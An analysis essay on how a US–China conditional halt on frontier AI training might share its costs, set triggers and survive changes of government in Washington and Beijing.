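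In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it means to lead in AI, on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. For a conditional halt, the capability named in the trigger is the one that matters. If the trigger were biological, negotiators would need to know the gap in biology, which none of these comparisons measures.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* for November that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), which covers the same research, adds that the American share of new computing power rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18 per cent of the chips, many of them weaker models. A treaty that limited the number of chips would therefore be harder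 on China than one that limited the number of operations.

These figures show where the chips are rather than who uses them. Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, so they may have access to more than 10 per cent. Even so, an American advantage of about seven to one in computing power has produced a lead of only months, probably in part because Chinese laboratories can learn from American models after their release.

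### When the leader stops first

Suppose each country must stop training when its own best model crosses the threshold. The United States crosses first and stops for 12 months. China, three months behind, keeps training until it reaches the threshold in month 3, then stops too. The two countries are level on that measure for the remaining nine months. If China starts seven months behind, it catches up in month 7 and they are level for five months.

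The United States gives up more when it starts with the larger lead, even though it then spends five months at equality rather than nine. If the lead shrinks steadily to zero, it averages about 0.4 months over the year when the initial gap is three months, and about 2 months when the initial gap is seven. Compared with keeping its initial lead all year, the United States loses an average of 2.6 months of lead in the first case and 5 months in the second.

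China could also cheat during those nine months. If it hid that it had reached the trigger and kept training at its old pace, it would end the year nine months ahead. An American negotiator would probably worry more about that than about the two countries being level for nine months while both complied.

The example assumes that China needs three months to repeat what American laboratories did in three. China could be faster if it copies released American models, or slower if it runs short of chips. The two countries would be level only on the ability that the trigger tests. The United States would still have far more computing power, and perhaps better models for other purposes.

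Stopping separately also undermines the purpose of the halt. At first only American laboratories have a model above the threshold, but by month 3 Chinese laboratories have one too. If the danger is loss of control, more laboratories can now lose control of a dangerous model. If the danger is help for terrorists, a Chinese company might publish its model's parameters unless the agreement forbids it.

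Bessent regards the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so he would object that this rule makes the United States give up that defence while China builds the models. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the same complaint about a much milder proposal, Amodei's plan to slow AI without halting it.

### When both stop together

If both countries stop as soon as either crosses the threshold, the trailing power has the opposite complaint. China would stop three months behind and still be three months behind when training resumed a year later, even though it had not built the dangerous model that caused the halt. This is close to the permanent second place that Salib expects Beijing to refuse. Because an American test result would have shut down Chinese laboratories, Chinese officials might also suspect that Washington had chosen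 the timing.

China's position could get worse by the time training resumed. If all the AI computing power delivered since 2022 is counted as 100 units, the United States has 72 and China has 10. Bogaart and colleagues report that new deliveries have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, a rate that would add roughly 150 units over the next 12 months. If the halt covered training but not chip purchases, and the United States received 78 per cent of the new units and China 10 per cent, the United States would resume with about 189 units and China with about 25. The ratio of US to Chinese computing power would rise only slightly, from 7.2 to 7.6, but the difference would grow from 62 units to 164.

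It is hard to know whether this would lengthen the American lead, because Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier at a similar ratio. But laboratories could keep running small experiments during the halt, and the side with more chips could run more of them and use the results in its first large training run afterwards. The two governments could also freeze the construction of data centres, though this would add to *g*, the value of everything else they lose by halting.

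A halt might also ease China's shortage of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. During a halt, chips used for training could serve customers instead. That would help a company with too few chips, but it probably wouldn't make its government content with second place.

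### Ways of sharing the cost

The table compares four designs for a 12-month halt, counting from the month the United States crosses the threshold. It assumes both countries progress at the same pace whenever they are training.

| Design | If China starts 3 months behind | If China starts 7 months behind | Likely objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop when either crosses, and resume together | It stays 3 months behind | It stays 7 months behind | China |
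| Each stops at its own crossing, and both resume in month 12 | Level from month 3, including when training resumes | Level from month 7, including when training resumes | United States |
| Each stops for 12 months from its own crossing | Level for 9 months, then 3 months behind again | Level for 5 months, then 7 months behind again | Both |
| Both stop together, and the leader compensates its rival | 3 months behind, with more chips or other benefits | 7 months behind, with more chips or other benefits | American supporters of chip controls |

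Staggered resumption makes the leader's loss temporary instead of permanent. With a three-month gap, American laboratories would restart in month 12 and Chinese ones in month 15, which would restore the United States' old lead. Washington would still dislike the nine months of equality. Beijing would have to keep its laboratories idle for three months while American ones trained, and could reasonably object that if the danger had passed for American laboratories, it had passed for Chinese ones too.

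The two governments could tie each restart of training to proof of better safeguards instead of a date. This would at least give Beijing a reason to wait if it had not yet fixed the problem. But the country with more chips and safety researchers would probably prove its safeguards first.

China might prefer to stop at the same time as the United States but resume earlier. If it were three months behind when both stopped and restarted in month 9, it would catch up by month 12. The United States would be very unlikely to agree, because China would be training towards the dangerous threshold while American laboratories were still idle.

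A halt would freeze the ranking of companies as well as countries, so some American companies might share China's objection. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan, Karpf reports, but unlike a halt, the plan would let them keep training.

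#### Paying the trailing power

Chips would probably be the most valuable compensation for China. In the example above, moving 2 units of computing power from the United States to China would reduce the American total by less than 3 per cent and increase China's by 20 per cent.

This is also why many Americans would object. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China's Communist Party close the gap. Anthropic argued in its paper on AI leadership in 2028 that America and its allies should not make it easier for China to catch up. A government that accepted this argument would see chips as the one thing it could not offer China in a deal.

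Negotiators might put the chips in a third country, where inspectors could check that the chips only ran existing models. That would suit a company like Moonshot, which needed more capacity to serve its customers. But most chips that can run a large model can also help train one. If the agreement collapsed and China gained control of the chips, it would resume training with more computing power than it had before.

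The United States could instead offer access to its models, perhaps for medicine and science. Anthropic would first have to change its policy, since it bars users in China. In September 2025 it also barred companies anywhere whose majority owners are in China, according to Chhabra. Beijing might not want its hospitals to depend on a model that an American company could switch off. Tariff cuts would avoid both problems, and the officials who handle the AI talks already negotiate over trade. But lower tariffs would not help a Chinese laboratory that resumed training with a seventh of its rival's computing power.

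### Amodei's plan and the Chinese objection

Amodei would slow AI development in three steps without giving up the American lead. Companies would first admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says the steps need not happen strictly in order, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

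Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a kind of private halt trigger, but it depends on the company's opinion, which a foreign government could not check.

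Anthropic has started with small delays. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If those six weeks set the whole American frontier back equally, they would use up almost half of a three-month lead. But OpenAI or Google could move ahead in the meantime, so the delay may hurt Anthropic more than the United States.

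To protect the American lead, Amodei asked Washington in a September essay not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry responded to the chief executive's personal essay as if it were American policy, calling it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

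Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Both were speaking to Global Times, a state newspaper, so their comments are not independent evidence of Chinese opinion. But Xiang's point is fair, since American laboratories would slow down by choice and Chinese laboratories for lack of chips.

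Amodei's position makes more sense if the lead is treated as time the United States can use for safety. Even if its rival promises nothing, a country seven months ahead can slow down for three months and stay in front, which a country only three months ahead cannot do. Chip controls may therefore make it easier for Washington to slow down alone, but they make it harder to get Beijing to agree to stop. Giving China chips in return for a joint halt would have the opposite effect. An American government can hardly pursue both strategies fully, and Amodei's call to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls" does not resolve that conflict.

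### OpenAI's common limits

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the "common limits" for AI laboratories that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. This resembles a conditional halt in which each developer stops when it reaches the limit itself and resumes when its safety work is ready.

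The longer the leader took to reach the milestone, the more of its lead it would lose. If it needed two months and its closest rival was three months behind, it would resume training with a one-month lead. It would regain the two months it lost if the rival later had to spend two months at the same limit, but not if the rival had never accepted the limit and kept training.

The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Perplexity is another way to express loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. A laboratory can measure loss before releasing a model and without recruiting hundreds of volunteers, a great advantage over the biological trial.

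Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, responded on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But he objected that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. He also thought that laboratories could easily game a limit on loss, and that such a limit would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

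This weakness could favour the trailing power. A Chinese laboratory with fewer chips might pretrain a weaker model, then improve it with reinforcement learning until it was as dangerous as an American one. The American laboratory would have to stop at the loss limit while the Chinese laboratory was still allowed to train. Loss also depends on the text a model predicts, so the two countries would need a text that neither had used in training and would have to decide its mix of English and Chinese.

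### Models that the public count misses

Raschka's three-month figure measures the gap between open-weight and closed models. It is relevant to China only because the best open-weight model happens to be Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on the same day, even though that frontier was American, so an open-weight model's lag doesn't measure how far behind its country is.

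The gap also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot let customers use Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 12 days before it published the parameters. Counted from that date, the gap was 52 days. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on another index from the same firm, Artificial Analysis. That put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. A negotiator who wanted the gap to look small would prefer that index.

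Unreleased models could matter much more. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the best private models were four months ahead of the public ones in the United States and one month ahead in China, the real gap would be six months instead of three, and the two countries in the first example would be level for six months instead of nine. If Chinese laboratories were holding back more than American ones, the gap would shrink.

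A halt trigger has to cover unreleased models, because a model crosses the threshold inside a laboratory before the public can use it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These figures help somewhat, but they do not establish how far the company's private models are ahead of a Chinese laboratory's. To measure that gap, both governments would have to let someone run the same tests on models that neither wants the other to see.

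A model can also trail the frontier by half a year and still be dangerous. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The size of the gap determines which country loses more from a halt, but it does not show whether either has already crossed the threshold.

Open weights make it harder to say which country has crossed a shared threshold. Suppose a Chinese model tests below the threshold, its developer publishes the weights, and a company in a third country trains the model further until it crosses. If that counted as China crossing the threshold, China would have to stop training because of a foreign company's work. If it counted for neither country, a laboratory could avoid the trigger by publishing a model just below the threshold and leaving others to finish it.

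## Would a shared trigger survive political change in Washington and Beijing?

Even if the United States and China settled who should bear the burden of a halt, years might pass before anything set off the trigger, and other people might be in power by then. New leaders might not fear the danger. They could still fear it but care more about growth or winning. Or they could have the same fears and priorities as their predecessors but refuse to let an agreement with a rival restrict them. Any of these changes can end a halt, and the last two can do so even while both governments still fear the danger.

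### Washington since 2023

Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers to tell the government about their safety tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The requirement lasted less than 15 months, because Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

The change of president does not fully explain why the official dialogue between the United States and China on AI lapsed. The two governments met in May 2024, when Biden had eight months left in office, and his administration never held a second round. Biden's officials took the danger from AI seriously but had other things to do, and the one meeting had gone badly.

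Some of Biden's AI policy continued or returned under other names. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which kept testing models for biological and cyber dangers. A year later, according to Xiao, the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, which covered malicious use of advanced AI and promoted evaluations of frontier models.

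Trump's own remarks are harder to follow. In his "hoax" posts of September 14, 2026, he called fears of AI "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia or warnings about global warming, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). On September 20, his treasury secretary discussed AI risks with Chinese officials in New York. On September 22, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Roytburg reported. On September 24, hours before he met Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

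According to the Chinese account of that meeting, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. *‘Always under human control’: Xi takes a US-China AI dialogue to Trump* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House had not published its own account by the next morning. Beijing had an interest in making Trump sound cooperative, but he did approve the dialogue and the incident channel that week.

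Trump's public dismissals may have been partly aimed at investors, since warnings about AI had just sent stocks falling. He was milder in Shenzhen in November, where he told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have guardrails "at least" at a minimal level. When the interviewer asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that he also said he would not allow strong regulation to suppress the technology. Trump's stated fear of AI rose and fell within ten weeks, but his opposition to binding limits hardly changed.

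### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Trump can still veto bills until January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house. A treaty would need 67 Senate votes. The election has made new AI laws more likely, but probably only laws that Trump would sign or that many Republicans support.

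The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is the bill that comes closest to requiring a halt. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain warning traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The bill lapses with the current Congress in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. An American law would not need China's agreement, so it would be simpler to pass than a treaty but easier to attack for giving China an advantage.

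The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent over the internet. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) also describes Senate bills that would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, have the Commerce Department track chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Members who support these bills would be unlikely to vote for an agreement that gave China chips in return for its cooperation.

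### How far Chinese policy depends on Xi

China removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and Xi has no obvious successor. He will be 74 when the Communist Party holds its next congress, due in 2027. An agreement with him would not face an opposition party or a hostile legislature, as one with an American president could, but nobody in China could easily stop him from abandoning it. In October 2022 Xi defended his strict "zero-COVID" policy at a party congress, and less than two months later, after protests and heavy economic losses, his government dropped most of it.

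Official concern about AI safety has grown under Xi, but it has always come with a larger drive for growth and independence from foreign technology. When the Politburo studied AI in April 2025, Xi spoke of unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response. The same session stressed self-reliance, particularly in advanced chips and basic software. That August, the government set a target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027. The State Council listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not in its plan for 2025.

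In July 2026, Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech in Shanghai to safety, as Xiao notes, a significant share that still does not show what he would give up for it. In a September article warning about American models, Chen Yixin, the security minister, also called AI "the main battleground" of technological competition, according to RTL Today. A successor might take the danger as seriously as Xi does, because Chinese regulators and scientists have included it in technical documents that do not depend on his speeches. But those documents contain no instruction to put safety ahead of growth.

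### Trade, Taiwan and chips

China has suspended talks on shared dangers before over unrelated disputes. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing broke off talks with Washington on climate change and several military matters. It resumed the climate talks about three months later. In July 2024, two months after the AI dialogue, it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Chinese leaders still worried about floods and nuclear war, but they cared more about Taiwan at those moments, and suspending talks was an easy way to show it.

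The same thing could happen to AI talks. The Heritage Foundation (2026) reported in September that the White House was still holding up a Taiwan arms package worth more than $14 billion, and that Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". If he approves the package, Beijing may suspend the AI talks in response. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged after the May summit that China wanted to extend the trade truce, gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. Xi's main requests in September also included looser chip controls, according to Roytburg. China may therefore value the AI dialogue partly as a way to get other things, and might lose interest if it did not get them.

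On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration tightened the controls instead. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify their users. Exporters need additional licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which Washington considers likely smuggling routes. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

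The Treasury Department wrote the rule with the National Security Council, and the Treasury secretary also leads the American side in the AI talks. Chinese negotiators will therefore discuss shared risks with the department that just made it harder for their companies to train models. ABC News reported that Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, so American officials link chips to the wider relationship too.

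Xiao had advised both governments in September to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead anyway. The May meeting in Beijing had also gone ahead, despite American sanctions on Chinese companies and a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of stealing AI on an industrial scale (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). Contacts have thus held up better in 2026 than in 2022 or 2024. One reason may be that both presidents want trade deals this year. Another may be that the AI talks have not yet required much of either side.

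Chip controls may also become less useful in a bargain. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was many years behind. If it catches up, the United States will have less leverage from offering chips in return for a halt or threatening to withhold them.

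The two leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Trump said in early December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026), a short report that does not mention AI. The subjects left over from Shenzhen are tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires in January. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet. That focus on the presidents might help the AI dialogue, or tariffs might take up most of their attention.

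### What outlasted Biden

The change of president in January 2025 is the best available test of whether American policy on shared AI dangers lasts.

| Policy under Biden | Under Trump | Cost to American AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports on safety tests of the largest models | Revoked in January 2025 | Some |
| Voluntary government tests of frontier models | Continued under a new name | Little |
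| Statement with China on human control of nuclear launch | Still stands, and Trump reached a vaguer understanding on military operations | None |
| Limits on chip exports to China | Looser for some chips, then stricter for rented computing | None, and some protection from rivals |
| Licences for chip exports to most of the world | Not enforced from 2025, rescinded in November 2026 | Little for most, more for chipmakers |
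| Official AI talks with China | None until September 2026 | None |

The policies that lasted put little burden on American developers. The reporting duty ended, even though it required only information and was far milder than a halt. Fear of biological attack, which appears in both administrations' policy documents, seems to have lasted better than any rule. Fear of losing control of AI has lasted less well, at least in Trump's public remarks.

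This supports only a weak form of the claim that some shared fears last. Agencies such as the Commerce Department's testing centre may keep working on a danger because they have staff and a budget for it, even after the president loses interest. The evidence also covers only one change of president, and a later one could go differently. Nothing in the record suggests that a new president would feel bound by a predecessor's promise to stop an industry.

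### Two agreements that ended before the danger did

Under the Iran nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran limited its enrichment of uranium and admitted inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would then need at least a year to make enough material for a bomb, instead of two or three months. China was one of the seven countries that negotiated the deal. Most members of both houses of the US Congress opposed it but lacked the votes to block it.

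Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. International inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits, but he objected that some of the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. In 2023 a senior Pentagon official estimated that Iran could make enough material for a bomb in about 12 days. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The fear of an Iranian bomb has lasted years longer than the deal. BigGo Finance reported that Trump, in Shenzhen, named preventing one as an interest that the United States and China shared.

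Chinese negotiators therefore know from experience that an American president can leave an agreement the other side is keeping, and that this president has done so. They might ask for most of their benefits before an American election. Washington would probably want to withhold them until China had shown that it would comply.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had much stronger support. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty had no end date, but the right to inspect ended in 2001, so inspectors could not settle the dispute when the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violations too. It later said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, just under the 500-kilometre limit.

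China's absence from the treaty also made it less attractive to the United States and Russia. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would break the treaty if China belonged to it. Russian leaders had complained for years that neighbouring countries could build missiles that the treaty barred Russia from having. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, left in August, and about two weeks later tested a missile the treaty had banned.

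By then, both Washington and Moscow seem to have thought having the missiles was more useful than limiting them, even though both still feared nuclear war. A third country with frontier models could undermine a training halt in a similar way. If a company in the Gulf or Europe kept training while American and Chinese laboratories paused, officials in Washington and Beijing would have an argument for leaving the agreement even if they still feared the danger.

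### What could make a trigger last

A conditional halt could fail before or after it is triggered. Before the trigger, staying in the agreement costs almost nothing, so a president who opposes it might not bother to leave, and could instead cut the testers' budget or raise the threshold with few people noticing. Once laboratories have stopped, each month of the halt costs money, and the pressure to leave will be public and strong.

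#### Legislation

A treaty would give a halt more standing than a presidential order, but Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty even though 93 senators had voted for it. American presidents have usually been able to leave treaties without asking the Senate. Congress has tried to prevent this in one case, with a 2023 law that bars a president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested that law in court. Congress could attach a similar provision to a halt, or write the trigger into American law, so that laboratories would still have to stop if the president left the agreement.

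A president can also decline to enforce a law or rule. According to The Korea Times, the Commerce Department announced in early 2025 that it would not enforce Biden's worldwide chip rule but did not formally rescind it until November 2026, and in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reached data centres used by Chinese companies. A law that let outsiders sue a laboratory for continuing to train would be harder to ignore. No Chinese court could enforce a law against the party's leadership, so American negotiators would gain little from asking for one, though it would oblige regulators to hire people and write procedures.

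#### Technical staff who know each other

Xiao recommends a joint technical working group that meets regularly, and emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. The two governments have begun to build similar contacts in other fields. After the September summit, they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

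Modest technical links have outlasted larger agreements. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, offices that exchange notices about missiles. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of long-range missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Such notices take little effort and are useful to both sides. Technical staff could similarly keep a trigger's tests up to date through a change of government, but they could not order a laboratory to stop training.

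#### Agreed tests

The quarrel over the Russian missile's range shows why the two countries would have to agree on who measures, as well as on the threshold. For a training halt, American and Chinese testers could run the same test on the same models every few months from the day of signing, long before any model came near the threshold. A new government would then inherit a record of results that its own experts had helped to produce. Because developers' best tests can become too easy within a year, the agreement would also need a way to replace a test without renegotiating everything else.

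Trump objected mainly to the Iran deal's terms, so good measurement would not have saved it. Agreed tests protect an agreement from disputes about facts, but less so from a leader who thinks his predecessor made a bad deal.

#### Costs for leaving

The simplest penalty for leaving a halt is that the other side starts training again. Suppose that a halt has six months left, that training has benefits worth 1 a month to each country, and that being the only one to train is worth another 1 in total. A new US president who puts the harm from each country's training at 4 would gain 3 by leaving if China kept its laboratories closed. If China restarted at once, the total harm would be 8 and he would lose 2, so he would stay. But a president who puts the harm from each country's training at 2 would gain 2 by leaving even if China restarted. The threat would therefore deter a leader who is somewhat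 afraid of the danger, but not one who thinks it is a hoax.

For such a leader, the penalty would have to be the loss of something he valued for other reasons. China could threaten to restrict its exports of rare earths, which American industry needs and which the two countries were still arguing about in Shenzhen. The United States could deliver any compensation in instalments and stop them if China left. Both penalties would tie the halt to trade, so a government angry about tariffs might leave a halt that it still thought wise. A long notice period avoids that problem. Six months' notice, which the INF Treaty required, would give Congress, the companies and the other government time to argue with a president before training resumed, though it would not force him to change his mind.
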